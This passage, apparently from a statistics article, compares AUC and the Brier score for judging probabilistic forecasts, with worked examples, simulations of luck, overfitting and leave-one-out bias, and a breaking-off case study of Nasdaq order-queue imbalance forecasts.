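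Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, avoid choosing boundaries. They replace the forecasts with the values that would have scored best, on the condition that a higher forecast never gets a lower replacement. They sort the cases from the lowest forecast to the highest and list the outcomes, here 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, they average the two, and they continue until nothing is out of order. Only the middle pair needs averaging here, which gives 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. These recalibrated forecasts score 0.083. Subtracting this from the original score gives miscalibration, and subtracting it from the base-rate forecast's score gives discrimination.

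| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Mean squared residual | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.153 | 0.889 |
| 0.54, 0.52, 0.51, 0.49, 0.48, 0.46 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.234 | 0.889 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 | 0.372 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.455 | 0.889 |

The three sets differ only in miscalibration. Like AUC, this version of discrimination depends only on the order of the forecasts, and Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to AUC. When they plotted the entries in a forecasting contest, AUC was closely associated with discrimination but only weakly with the Brier score.

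The recalibration uses the outcomes, so it benefits from hindsight. Discrimination measured this way can't be negative, and a forecaster who guesses at random will usually score slightly above zero. Six cases are far too few to establish that the original forecaster's true miscalibration was 0.070.

The two versions also lead to different results for a forecaster who says 25% on every wet day and 75% on every dry day. This forecaster has an AUC of 0 and a mean squared residual of 0.5625. They have full discrimination under Murphy's version, because their forecasts separate the wet days from the dry days perfectly, but none under the version that requires an increasing order.

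Baker, Bosch and colleagues, in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, defend AUC against critics who blame it for poor practice in areas such as predicting which students will drop out. They accept that AUC doesn't measure calibration, but point out that many other common measures, including the share of correct calls, don't either. They advise also reporting a measure of calibration when calibration matters.

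### Formulas for a calibrated forecaster

For calibrated forecasts, both measures depend only on how spread out the forecasts are. Suppose that the base rate is one half. The variance formula for perfect forecasts then holds for any calibrated ones, because each $f_k$ equals $p_k$:

$$\text{mean squared residual} = \tfrac14 - \text{Var}(p)$$

For AUC, suppose two cases drawn at random have forecasts $p$ and $p'$, with $p$ the higher. The forecaster orders the pair correctly if the event happens only in the case with the higher forecast, which has probability $p(1-p')$, and wrongly if it happens only in the other, which has probability $p'(1-p)$. The difference is $p - p'$. Averaged over all draws, the probability of a correctly ordered pair minus the probability of a wrongly ordered one is therefore the mean absolute difference between two forecasts, $E|p-p'|$.

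At a base rate of one half, exactly one of two random events happens half of the time. Among those pairs, the share in the right order minus the share in the wrong order is $2\,\text{AUC} - 1$. This gives $E|p-p'| = \tfrac12(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$, or

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac12 + E|p-p'|$$

For a base rate $b$ other than one half, the one quarter becomes $b(1-b)$, and the mean absolute difference in the AUC formula must be divided by $4b(1-b)$. Baranovski (2026) also proves the first of these results in *One Curve, Different Weights*.

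### Why a weak signal barely changes the mean squared residual

Suppose a calibrated forecaster says $\tfrac12 + d$ for half of the cases and $\tfrac12 - d$ for the other half. The variance of the forecasts is $d^2$. Two random forecasts are the same half of the time and $2d$ apart the other half, so their mean absolute difference is $d$. The AUC is therefore $0.5 + d$ and the mean squared residual is $0.25 - d^2$. Forecasts of 51% and 49% give an AUC of 0.51 and a mean squared residual of 0.2499. Forecasts of 60% and 40%, which are ten times as far from 50%, raise the AUC to 0.60 but lower the mean squared residual only to 0.24.

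Something similar happens if the forecasts are spread evenly from $\tfrac12 - h$ to $\tfrac12 + h$. The variance is $h^2/3$ and the mean absolute difference is $2h/3$, so

$$\left(\text{AUC} - \tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac43\left(\tfrac14 - \text{mean squared residual}\right)$$

| Calibrated forecasts spread evenly over | AUC | Mean squared residual | Skill against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% to 51% | 0.507 | 0.24997 | 0.01% |
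| 40% to 60% | 0.567 | 0.2467 | 1.3% |
| 30% to 70% | 0.633 | 0.2367 | 5.3% |
| 20% to 80% | 0.700 | 0.2200 | 12% |
| 0% to 100% | 0.833 | 0.1667 | 33% |

An AUC of 0.70 sounds much better than a mean squared residual of 0.22, but here they describe the same forecasts.

The factor 4/3 is the largest possible for calibrated forecasts at this base rate. The mean absolute difference is four times the covariance between the forecasts and their ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1. These ranks have a variance of at most 1/12, so the mean absolute difference can't exceed $2/\sqrt3$ times the standard deviation of the forecasts. Evenly spaced forecasts reach this limit. A calibrated forecaster with an AUC of 0.70 must therefore have a mean squared residual of 0.22 or lower, and a forecaster with the same AUC and a higher residual must be miscalibrated (luck aside).

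Forecasters with strong but rare information can improve on a constant 50% by much more, in mean squared residual, than others with the same AUC. Suppose someone knows the outcome for certain in 2% of cases, split equally between events that happen and events that don't, and says 50% the rest of the time. Their AUC is about 0.52 and their mean squared residual is 0.245, compared with 0.25 for a constant 50%. Evenly spread forecasts with the same AUC would score 0.2497. The rule that a weak signal affects the mean squared residual only through its square therefore applies when every forecast is close to 50%, but not when a few confident forecasts are mixed with many uninformative ones.

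### Checking calibration with AUC

These formulas use only the forecasts, so they give the AUC that a forecaster should have if calibrated. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls this the implied AUC and uses it in credit risk, where a bank knows its forecasts long before it knows who will default. For pairs drawn with replacement from the original six forecasts, the mean absolute difference is 0.3, so the implied AUC is 0.8. Squeezing the forecasts towards 50% reduces the implied AUC to 0.53, but the actual AUC is still 0.889. With thousands of cases, a gap that large would show that the forecaster was much too timid.

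*Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (2020) extends the idea to the whole ROC curve and uses it to test calibration. Rescaling the forecasts changes the implied curve but not the ordinary ROC curve. The test doesn't require grouping the forecasts.

### When AUC rewards a false ranking

The mean squared residual is a proper score, so it rewards honest probabilities. AUC can't do this because it depends only on the order of the probabilities, and many different sets of probabilities have the same order. Simon Byrne shows in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* that AUC doesn't always reward an honest ranking either.

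Byrne's counterexample has four events and three possible results. With probability 1/2, only the first and second events happen. With probability 7/16, only the third happens, and with probability 1/16, only the fourth. The chances of the four events are therefore 1/2, 1/2, 7/16 and 1/16. An honest ranking ties the first two events for first and has an expected AUC of 31/48. Moving the third event to the top raises the expected AUC to 33/48, even though it is less likely than either of the first two.

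This is because AUC is the share of available pairs that are ordered correctly, and the number of pairs depends on how many events happen. If the first two events happen, there are four pairs, and the false ranking orders two of them wrongly, which lowers AUC by 1/2. If only the third event happens, there are three pairs, and the false ranking orders two more of them correctly, which raises AUC by 2/3. The gain is slightly less likely than the loss but larger.

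Byrne calls the example contrived and proves that the problem disappears if the outcomes are independent or if the number of events that will happen is fixed. He mentions a contest to predict links in a social network in which the organisers told competitors that exactly half of the 8,960 possible links existed. The problem could matter more in a contest to predict which countries will have a recession, because recessions tend to happen in several countries at once. Counting the correctly ordered pairs without dividing by the total would also remove the incentive.

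More generally, when forecasters are compared by AUC, the winner may have terrible probabilities. *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration* (Wüthrich, 2022) proves that this can't happen if all the candidates are calibrated. (The Gini index is a rescaled AUC when the outcomes are yes or no.) The true chances given all the available information are more spread out than any other calibrated forecasts that use that information, so they have the largest mean absolute difference and the highest AUC. Insurers, for whom Wüthrich writes, would have to check calibration before comparing Gini indices.

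### The mean squared residual as the cost of decisions

The mean squared residual can also be read as the average cost of decisions people make with the forecasts. Suppose a farmer can protect a crop against frost. Protecting it needlessly costs $c$, and failing to protect it when frost comes costs $1-c$, so $c$ is the false alarm's share of the combined cost of the two mistakes. If the chance of frost is $q$, protecting has an expected cost of $(1-q)c$ and doing nothing has an expected cost of $q(1-c)$, so protecting is cheaper when $q$ is greater than $c$. A farmer who trusts the forecast $p$ should therefore protect whenever $p$ is above $c$.

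Now imagine many farmers whose values of $c$ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, all using the same forecast. If there is no frost, those with $c$ below $p$ protected their crops needlessly and each pay $c$. If there is frost, those with $c$ above $p$ did nothing and each pay $1-c$. The average costs are

$$\int_0^p c\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

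Each average cost is half of the squared residual. Doubling the cost of both mistakes therefore makes the overall average cost equal to the mean squared residual. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) proves this with the doubled costs and traces a similar result back to Murphy.

A farmer who always hears 50% protects the crop whenever a false alarm would cost less than a miss. On the doubled scale, farmers who do this lose 0.25 on average, whatever the weather. Forecasts score below 0.25 only if the decisions they lead to cost less, averaged over all values of $c$, than always guarding against the more expensive mistake.

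This also explains the squares in the formulas for weak signals. A forecast of 51% instead of 50% changes the decision only for farmers whose $c$ is between 50% and 51%. There are few such farmers, and each gains little because the two options are almost equally good for them.

An average over all values of $c$ can hide differences between users. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the average cost against $c$. This plot is called a Murphy curve, and the area under it is the mean squared residual. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster is better for every user. If the curves cross, the better forecaster depends on the user's $c$.

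### Hand's objection to AUC

In 2009 the statistician David Hand objected that comparing forecasters by AUC means judging them by different standards. Baranovski's version of the argument uses the Youden index, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate at a given threshold. AUC minus one half is the average Youden index over thresholds, with each threshold weighted by how many of the forecaster's forecasts are near it. For calibrated forecasts, the skill score against the base rate averages the same index with equal weight on all thresholds from 0 to 1.

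If calibrated forecasts are spread evenly from 40% to 60% and the base rate is 50%, the Youden index averages 0.067 over thresholds in that range. AUC is 0.5 plus this average, or 0.567. The skill score instead averages the index over all thresholds from 0% to 100%. The index is zero outside the 40% to 60% range, because every forecast there gets the same yes-or-no call. Only a fifth of the thresholds fall inside the range, so the skill score is a fifth of 0.067, or 1.3%.

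For another forecaster, whose forecasts run from 0% to 100%, AUC averages over the whole range. The first forecaster's AUC therefore depends on farmers with values of $c$ near 50%, while the second's depends on all farmers. Hand considered this incoherent, because how much a false alarm costs a farmer doesn't depend on who made the forecast. He proposed replacing AUC with the H-measure, which uses the same distribution of costs for every forecaster. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, find that the Gini index has the same dependence on the forecaster when the forecasts are of amounts rather than yes-or-no events. They recommend the discrimination term from Murphy's decomposition instead.

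Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reply that Hand assumed a particular way of choosing thresholds, in which each user picks the best one for their costs. Someone could instead use the forecasts only as a ranking and act on a certain share of the cases. Suppose that this share equals the miss's share of the combined cost, so that a user for whom misses make up 30% of the cost acts on the top 30% of cases. With costs spread evenly as before, the average cost is

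$$b(1-b)(1 - 2\,\text{AUC}) + \tfrac13$$

A higher AUC then always means a lower cost, and the distribution of costs is the same for every forecaster.

In one example, model A has an AUC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.33, and model B has an AUC of 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.24. Model A is better by AUC, but its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get.

| How users choose the threshold | Average cost with A | Average cost with B |
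|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to their cost ratio $c$ | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To act on a share of cases set by their costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| The best threshold, chosen in hindsight | 0.095 | 0.209 |

Users who rely on the ranking should choose A, while those who take the probabilities at face value should choose B. If face-value users had only A, they would do better to ignore its forecasts and guard against the more serious mistake, for a loss of 0.25.

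However, at a base rate of one half, the formula for relying only on a ranking gives an average cost of 1/3 when the ranking is useless, and the cost falls below 0.25 only when the AUC is above 2/3. B, with an AUC of 0.67, is therefore only just below 0.25 in the third row. The same formula gives the mean squared residual of anyone who spreads their forecasts evenly from 0 to 1, regardless of how much they know. With an AUC of 0.60, such a forecaster has a real signal but scores 0.283, which is worse than a constant 50%.

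In Baranovski's view, AUC treats all forecasters alike when read as a measure of ranking, but not when read as an average over users who weigh false positives and false negatives differently. The reply therefore works for users with a fixed capacity, such as the clinic with 100 appointments, but Hand's objection still holds for people who act when a risk is above some level.

Even for users with a fixed capacity, the forecaster with the higher AUC can be the worse choice. Baranovski imagines a lender with ten applicants, of whom five will repay, and enough money for three loans. One model has an AUC of 0.80, and two of its top three applicants repay. The other has an AUC of only 0.72, but all of its top three repay. The first model has a higher AUC because it better ranks people lower down the list, who won't get loans anyway.

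The mean squared residual has a similar weakness, since it gives equal weight to all values of $c$, including ones a user may never face. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends averaging the cost only over a plausible range of $c$. It also considers restricting AUC this way, but prefers the restricted Brier score. Restricting the range changes the baseline that the constant 50% forecast sets. If a doctor would treat a patient at any risk above some level between 5% and 20%, a constant 50% forecast means treating everyone, and a forecaster has to do better than that policy.

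## Simulations of luck, overfitting and cross-validation

Most of the formulas so far describe long-run averages, but real evaluations have a limited number of cases, so worthless forecasts can do well by chance. Simulations show how often this happens, because whoever writes one sets the true probabilities and can make the forecasts worthless on purpose.

### Luck in the AUC

The standard error of an AUC is the typical size of its chance variation from one sample to the next. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its square, the variance, when there are no ties. With $A$ for the true AUC, it is

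$$\text{Var}(\text{AUC}) = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random events that happened both have higher forecasts than one that didn't, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one event that happened has a higher forecast than two that didn't. If the forecasts contain no information, any three cases are equally likely to come in any order, so $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are both 1/3. With $A = 1/2$, the formula becomes

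$$\text{Var}(\text{AUC}) = \frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}$$

With 50 cases of each outcome, the standard error of the AUC is 0.058. An AUC of 0.60 is therefore 1.7 standard errors above 0.5, and a worthless forecaster does at least that well about 4% of the time. That is weak evidence of skill, and weaker if the analyst tried several forecasters. Among twenty unrelated worthless forecasters, the chance that at least one reaches 0.60 is about 58%.

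| Cases of each outcome | Standard error of a worthless forecaster's AUC | AUC it exceeds about 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.132 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.53 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.51 |

For very small samples, counting is easier than simulating. Three events that happened and three that didn't can be ranked in 20 orders, two of which give an AUC of 8/9 or more. A forecaster with no skill would therefore match or beat the 0.889 of the six forecasts in the opening example one time in ten.

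When one outcome is rarer than the other, the standard error of AUC depends mainly on the number of cases with the rarer outcome. With ten events and 10,000 other cases, it is 0.091. In *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting*, Minus (2023) found in simulations that the reliability of AUC depends on the number of events, not on how rare they are.

### Confidence intervals for the AUC

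A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of samples. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025) propose a new one for AUC in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*. A U-statistic is an average over all pairs (or other small groups) of cases, and statisticians have a general theory of how much such averages vary. Most older intervals, including DeLong's popular one, treat the numbers of events and non-events as fixed in advance. The new interval treats only the total as fixed, since that is usually all researchers control.

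Kampf and colleagues tested the intervals on 10,000 simulated samples per setting, with normally distributed forecasts.

| Cases | True AUC | New interval contains it | DeLong's interval contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.76 | 62% | 90% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 94% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.76 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 79% |
| 200 | 0.92 | 88% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 95% | 95% |

The new interval is too narrow in small samples and almost identical to DeLong's in large ones, so there seems to be little reason to prefer it. These simulations always had equal numbers of events and non-events, which isn't the situation the new interval was designed for. But in another set of simulations, where the numbers varied, it contained the true AUC only 73% of the time with 20 test cases, compared with 92% for DeLong's. With 20 cases, none of the intervals tested reached 95% coverage.

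### Testing the mean squared residual against 0.25

For the mean squared residual, the comparison with a constant 50% is a one-sample test, because the constant forecast scores exactly 0.25 on every case. The analyst squares each residual, takes the average $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the squares, and calculates

$$t = \frac{m - 0.25}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

In a large sample, a $t$ below about -1.65 is significant at the 5% level if the analyst is only looking for scores better than 0.25. For the six forecasts, $m$ is 0.153, $s$ is 0.164 and the standard error is 0.067, so $t$ is -1.4. The probability of getting a result at least this good by luck is about 10%, as with the AUC.

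Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, derived an expression for this sampling error and checked it on synthetic forecasts. They found that the expression generally works well, but that establishing skill for infrequent events takes a few hundred forecasts. The formula also appears in *Appendix D Confidence Intervals* of the manual for METplus, a set of tools for checking weather forecasts.

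The test can greatly overstate certainty when large misses are possible but none has occurred yet. If someone gives five events a 99% chance and all five happen, the squared residuals are identical, so the standard error is zero and the forecasts seem certain to beat 0.25. But by the midpoint rule, 99% does worse than 50% on average whenever the true chance is below 74.5%, and five events with a 74.5% chance all happen 23% of the time.

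Showing that the mean squared residual is below 0.25 also takes more data than showing that the AUC is above 0.5. The calibrated forecaster who says 60% for half of the cases and 40% for the rest leans the right way 60% of the time. That is 10 percentage points above the rate that gives an AUC of 0.5, which is 50%, but only 5 points above the rate that gives a mean squared residual of 0.25, which is 55%. About 100 cases are therefore enough to put the AUC two standard errors above 0.5, but it takes about 400 to put the mean squared residual two standard errors below 0.25. For forecasts of 51% and 49%, the numbers are about 10,000 and 40,000.

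### Perfect forecasters have bad luck too

Hoessly's simulations of perfect forecasts, with 5,000 repetitions of each setting, also show how much their scores vary by luck.

| True chances | Median score | Middle 95% of scores, 300 cases | Middle 95%, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 0.167 | 0.144 to 0.190 | 0.154 to 0.179 |
| Loosely bunched around 50% | 0.200 | 0.180 to 0.220 | 0.189 to 0.211 |
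| From a model of osteoporosis, which 7% of people had | 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.074 | 0.045 to 0.065 |

Hoessly then added a random error of up to 20 percentage points to each of the evenly spread forecasts. The median score rose only from 0.167 to 0.179, and with 300 cases the middle 95% ran from 0.156 to 0.203. A perfect forecaster tested on one set of 300 cases could thus easily score worse than a flawed one tested on another set. (On the same cases the two share much of their luck, so the comparison is more reliable.)

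When the true chances were between 30% and 70%, perfect forecasts did worse than the null of always stating the observed base rate in about 3% of samples of 300. Failing to beat a null in one small test therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster has no information.

### Overfitting to pure noise

Linear regression shows how far chance patterns can improve a score on training data. The forecast is a weighted sum of predictors, and the analyst chooses the weights, or coefficients, that minimise the mean squared residual on the training data. If half of 200 training cases are events and the predictors are random numbers, the best forecast is a constant 50%, but the fitted coefficients won't be exactly zero.

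On average, each coefficient removes about 1/200 of the squared residuals by matching chance patterns. Twenty coefficients remove about a tenth, so the training score falls from 0.25 to about 0.225. The fitted forecasts are now spread around 50% with a variance of about 0.025. On the training data this variance counts in the forecaster's favour, as it would for a calibrated forecaster. On new data the forecasts are random guesses, so the same variance is added to one quarter and the score is about 0.275. (It is nearer 0.278 if the new cases also have new values of the predictors.)

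| | Mean squared residual, training data | Mean squared residual, new data | AUC, training data | AUC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on noise | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Constant 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With $k$ coefficients and $n$ cases, the two scores are roughly $\tfrac14(1-k/n)$ and $\tfrac14(1+k/n)$, so the problem shrinks as the training data grow. With 2,000 cases, the same regression would score about 0.2475 and 0.2525.

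Flexible methods with many predictors can do much worse. Kampf and colleagues used 648 measurements from electrocardiograms to predict which patients had obstructed coronary arteries. With 100 patients, a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum into a probability) had an AUC of 1 on its training data and 0.378 on the test data. With 13,538 patients, the figures were 0.709 and 0.578. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.999 on the training part of the full data and 0.599 on the rest (95% interval 0.583 to 0.615). The interval is entirely above 0.5, so there was some real signal, but its size could not have been guessed from the training AUC.

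Overfitting can also hide a signal. In another of their simulations, the true chances had an AUC of 0.74, but logistic regressions with 100 predictors and 800 training cases averaged only 0.68 on test data. DeLong's interval contained the fitted model's AUC in 95% of runs but contained 0.74 in only 68%. A confidence interval from test data describes one fitted forecaster, which may be much worse than the best one possible with the same predictors.

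### Why the usual AUC test fails on training data

The noise regression's training AUC of 0.68 is more than four standard errors above 0.5, using the standard error for a forecaster with no skill. An analyst applying the usual test would therefore find overwhelming evidence of skill. Lieli and Hsu (2018) explain why the test fails here in *Using the area under an estimated ROC curve to test the adequacy*.

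The simplest simulation has one predictor that is unrelated to the outcome. In any sample, events will by luck be slightly more common at high values of the predictor or slightly more common at low values. The fitted slope is positive in the first case and negative in the second, so either way the forecasts rank the training data slightly better than chance. The training AUC therefore almost never falls below 0.5, and a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 10% of the time.

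More predictors make this worse. Lieli and Hsu drew 10,000 samples for each setting, fitted a logistic regression to predictors that had nothing to do with the outcomes, and tested the training AUC at the 5% level. With normally distributed predictors and a base rate of 50%, the test wrongly found skill at these rates:

| Predictors | 100 cases | 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 26% |
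| 3 | 42% | 43% |
| 10 | 98% | 98% |

Collecting more data doesn't help, because the inflation in the AUC and its standard error shrink at the same rate.

Lieli and Hsu point to an influential paper on financial crises that reported a training AUC of 0.717, with a standard error of 0.0349, and compared it with 0.5 in the usual way. The gap is about six standard errors, but 20 coefficients fitted to noise can produce a gap of more than four, so this test couldn't establish that the crisis model had skill, though it may well have had some.

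### A corrected test

Testing on new data is the simple remedy, since the usual test works there, but cases set aside for testing can't be used for fitting. Cross-validation reduces this waste by dividing the data into parts, or folds. The analyst fits the model to all the folds but one, forecasts the cases in the remaining fold, and repeats this for each fold, so that every case has a forecast from a model that wasn't fitted to it.

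Lieli and Hsu propose an alternative that uses all the data for both fitting and testing. They worked out how the training AUC of a worthless model varies when the predictors are yes-or-no variables, and compare the observed AUC with that distribution instead of the usual one. To measure the benefit, they simulated 300 cases with two such predictors. One was useless, and the other raised the chance of the event from 50% to 67%, which corresponds to a true AUC of about 0.59.

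| Test at the 5% level | False alarms when both predictors are useless | Real signal detected |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected test on all the data | 4.8% | 75% |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 5.0% | 64% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 1.9% | 49% |
| Fit on half, test on half | 5.1% | 53% |
| Fit on 80%, test on 20% | 4.9% | 30% |

The common practice of holding back 20% of the data missed this signal more than two times in three.

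They also tried the corrected test on 1,000 German bank loans. A model using two facts about the size of the instalments had a training AUC of 0.542, which is 2.3 standard errors above 0.5 and clearly passes the usual test. The corrected test's threshold for significance is also 0.542, so the result is borderline. A second model, which used whether the borrower was a foreign worker and had a registered phone, had an AUC of 0.544, above its threshold of 0.538. When they instead split the data in half at random 1,000 times, this second model passed the test in 51% of the splits, so someone who used a single split could have reached either conclusion.

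Lieli and Hsu give the distribution explicitly only for two yes-or-no predictors, and it quickly becomes cumbersome with more. For other models, they recommend simulating the null distribution. The analyst draws outcomes and predictors from the data separately, which destroys any connection between them, then refits the model and records its training AUC. After many repetitions, these AUCs show how well the same fitting procedure does on noise. Resampling whole cases, the usual way to estimate sampling error, gives wrong answers here.

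### Leave-one-out testing can reverse a ranking

Cross-validation can also mislead, and this is easiest to see in its most extreme form, leave-one-out testing. Each fold is a single case, which the analyst forecasts with a model fitted to all the other cases. People often use this method when they have little data.

In one example of leave-one-out cross-validation, there are ten cases, five of which are events, and the model ignores all predictors and forecasts the average outcome in its training data. When the case left out is an event, four of the other nine are events, so the forecast is 4/9. When it is not an event, the forecast is 5/9. Every event therefore gets a lower forecast than every non-event, and the AUC is 0, the same as for a model that ranks the cases perfectly but in reverse, even though this model has no information about which cases are events. Every residual is 5/9 in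 size, so the mean squared residual is 25/81, or 0.309, compared with 0.25 for a constant 50%.

This happens because removing a case moves the average of the rest in the opposite direction. Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025) call this distributional bias in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* and prove that it affects every leave-one-out test that pools the forecasts before scoring them. The bias can also improve the scores. If the model forecasts one minus the average of the remaining cases, every event in the ten-case example gets 5/9 and every non-event gets 4/9. The AUC is then 1 and the mean squared residual is 0.198, both better than the nulls of 0.5 and 0.25, even though the model has no predictive information.

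With more cases, the effect on the mean squared residual shrinks. For 100 balanced cases, forecasting each case with the average of the other 99 gives a mean squared residual of 0.255. The AUC is still 0 because each "yes" case gets a forecast of 49/99 and each "no" case gets 50/99, and even this small difference puts every pair in the wrong order.

Real models use predictors, which partly mask the effect. Austin and colleagues simulated datasets of at least 250 cases with 20 random predictors, where a fair test would give an average AUC of 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23 under leave-one-out testing. The regressions used regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that pulled the forecasts towards the average. The AUC was 0 with a strong penalty, because the forecasts then contained little except the shifting average, and 0.48 with the weakest penalty. Random forests and a method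 that copies the outcomes of similar cases also averaged 0.48.

An analyst who sees an AUC of 0.23 might conclude that the forecasts reflect a real pattern in reverse, and flip them. The flipped forecasts would have an AUC of 0.77 in the same test but be worthless on new cases. The bias can also lead to a poor choice of model, because leave-one-out testing by AUC penalises the models that use the most regularisation, a standard protection against overfitting.

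Austin and colleagues fix the problem by also removing a random training case with the opposite outcome to the one left out. In the ten-case example, every training set then has four events and four non-events, so every forecast is 50%, the AUC is 0.5 and the mean squared residual is 0.25, as they should be. In their simulations on random data, the average AUC of logistic regression returned to about 0.5. Larger folds also work if every fold has exactly the same share of events, but some of the bias remains if the shares are only close.

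On 49 public datasets, each cut down to 50 cases, the correction raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81. For four published medical models, the gains were only 0.005 to 0.021. A higher AUC on real data doesn't prove that the correction is right, because the true AUC is unknown, but for the random data it is known, and only the corrected method recovers it. The size of the gains suggests that distributional bias matters most for small datasets and weak signals, where forecasters are also hardest to distinguish from a constant 50%.

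### From simulated to real forecasters

Nearly all of these simulations draw cases independently, but real events often happen together. If 100 forecasts consist of 20 groups of five, with the same forecast and the same outcome within each group, they contain only as much information as 20 cases. The usual standard error, which assumes independent cases, is then too small by a factor of about 2.2. Simulated training and test cases also come from the same source, while a model of share prices or elections must forecast a future that may differ from the past. A simulation can include either complication, but whoever designs it has to guess how strong to make it.

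A simulation also cannot give the probability that a particular success was luck. It gives error rates for forecasters known to be worthless or known to be good, but that probability also depends on how common each kind is. Lieli and Hsu's corrected test had a false alarm rate of about 5% and detected their real signal 75% of the time. If half of all tested forecasters had such a signal, about 6% of the successes would be false alarms. If only one in ten did, about 38% would be.

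## Held-out market data on the next move of a share price

Stock exchanges record so many price moves that luck can explain very little of a forecaster's score. Gould and Bonart took advantage of this by studying ten Nasdaq stocks. Their forecaster uses only the balance between shares in unfilled buy orders and in unfilled sell orders to estimate the probability that the next price move will be upwards. They measured its AUC and mean squared residual, compared both with the scores of a constant 50% forecast, and published the results for training and test data side by side.

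### Two queues and a price

Nasdaq keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, and the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask. The mid price is halfway between the two, and the spread is the gap between them. Orders must be priced in whole cents, and this one-cent step is called the tick. Since many traders offer the same price, queues of shares build up at the bid and the ask.

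Suppose the bid is $40.00, with 9,000 shares in its queue, and the ask is $40.01, with 3,000. There is no room for a new order between the two prices, so the mid price can change only when one of the queues runs out, as traders fill or cancel its orders. If the ask queue runs out first, the lowest asking price rises, and so does the mid price. A rise is more likely here because the ask queue is shorter.

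The queue imbalance expresses the difference on a scale from -1 to 1. With $n_b$ shares at the bid and $n_a$ at the ask, it is

$$I = \frac{n_b - n_a}{n_b + n_a}$$

In the example, it is 6,000/12,000, or 0.5. Equal queues have an imbalance of 0.

### From an imbalance to a probability

To turn the imbalance into a forecast, Gould and Bonart used a logistic regression with two coefficients:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_0 + x_1 I)}}$$

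The intercept $x_0$ sets the forecast for equal queues, and the slope $x_1$ sets how strongly it responds to the imbalance. If both are 0, the forecast is always 50%, so the null forecaster is a special case of the model. For Microsoft, the fitted intercept was 0.01 and the slope was 2.49, so an imbalance of 0.5 gives a 78% chance of an upward move. For Google, with an intercept of 0.03 and a slope of 0.54, the same imbalance gives only 57%.

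All ten intercepts were between -0.01 and 0.06, so the forecasts for equal queues are between 49.8% and 51.5%. A lean towards buyers therefore raises the chance of an upward move about as much as an equal lean towards sellers raises the chance of a downward one. The queues on the two sides also had similar average lengths, so upward and downward moves must have been about equally common, which makes a constant 50% forecast a natural baseline. Even if 51.5% of moves were upward, always forecasting 51.5% would give a mean squared residual of 0.2498 instead of 0.25, so using the base rate would hardly change the comparison.

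The intercepts for Cisco and Oracle were tiny, but too far above zero to be due to chance. Gould and Bonart note that both stocks rose considerably that year, and suggest that good news may have led people to buy regardless of the state of the queues.

### How they drew the cases

The data covers 2014. Gould and Bonart ranked Nasdaq stocks by the value of their trades, then took the top five that never traded above $50 and the top five that never traded below $100. A one-cent tick is a larger fraction of a low price than of a high one, so they call the first group large-tick stocks and the second group small-tick stocks. They also tried stocks priced in between, and some behaved like one group and some like the other. The gap between the two groups in their results is therefore clear partly because they left out the mid-priced stocks.

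The sample contains 100 price changes per stock for each day, none from the first or last half hour of trading. Each change is paired with the imbalance at a random moment after the previous change. The random 80/20 split left 5,040 test cases per stock.

Each price change supplies one case, so a wait of a tenth of a second counts as much as a wait of a minute. Observations of the order book at random times of day would fall within long waits more often, and might give somewhat different scores. Gould and Bonart got similar results when they picked a random change in the queues rather than a random moment.

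### Results on training and test data

| Stock | Slope | AUC, training | AUC, test | Mean squared residual, training | Mean squared residual, test | Skill against 50%, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2.49 | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.191 | 0.198 | 21% |
| Intel | 2.56 | 0.791 | 0.798 | 0.186 | 0.183 | 27% |
| Micron | 2.03 | 0.747 | 0.752 | 0.204 | 0.202 | 19% |
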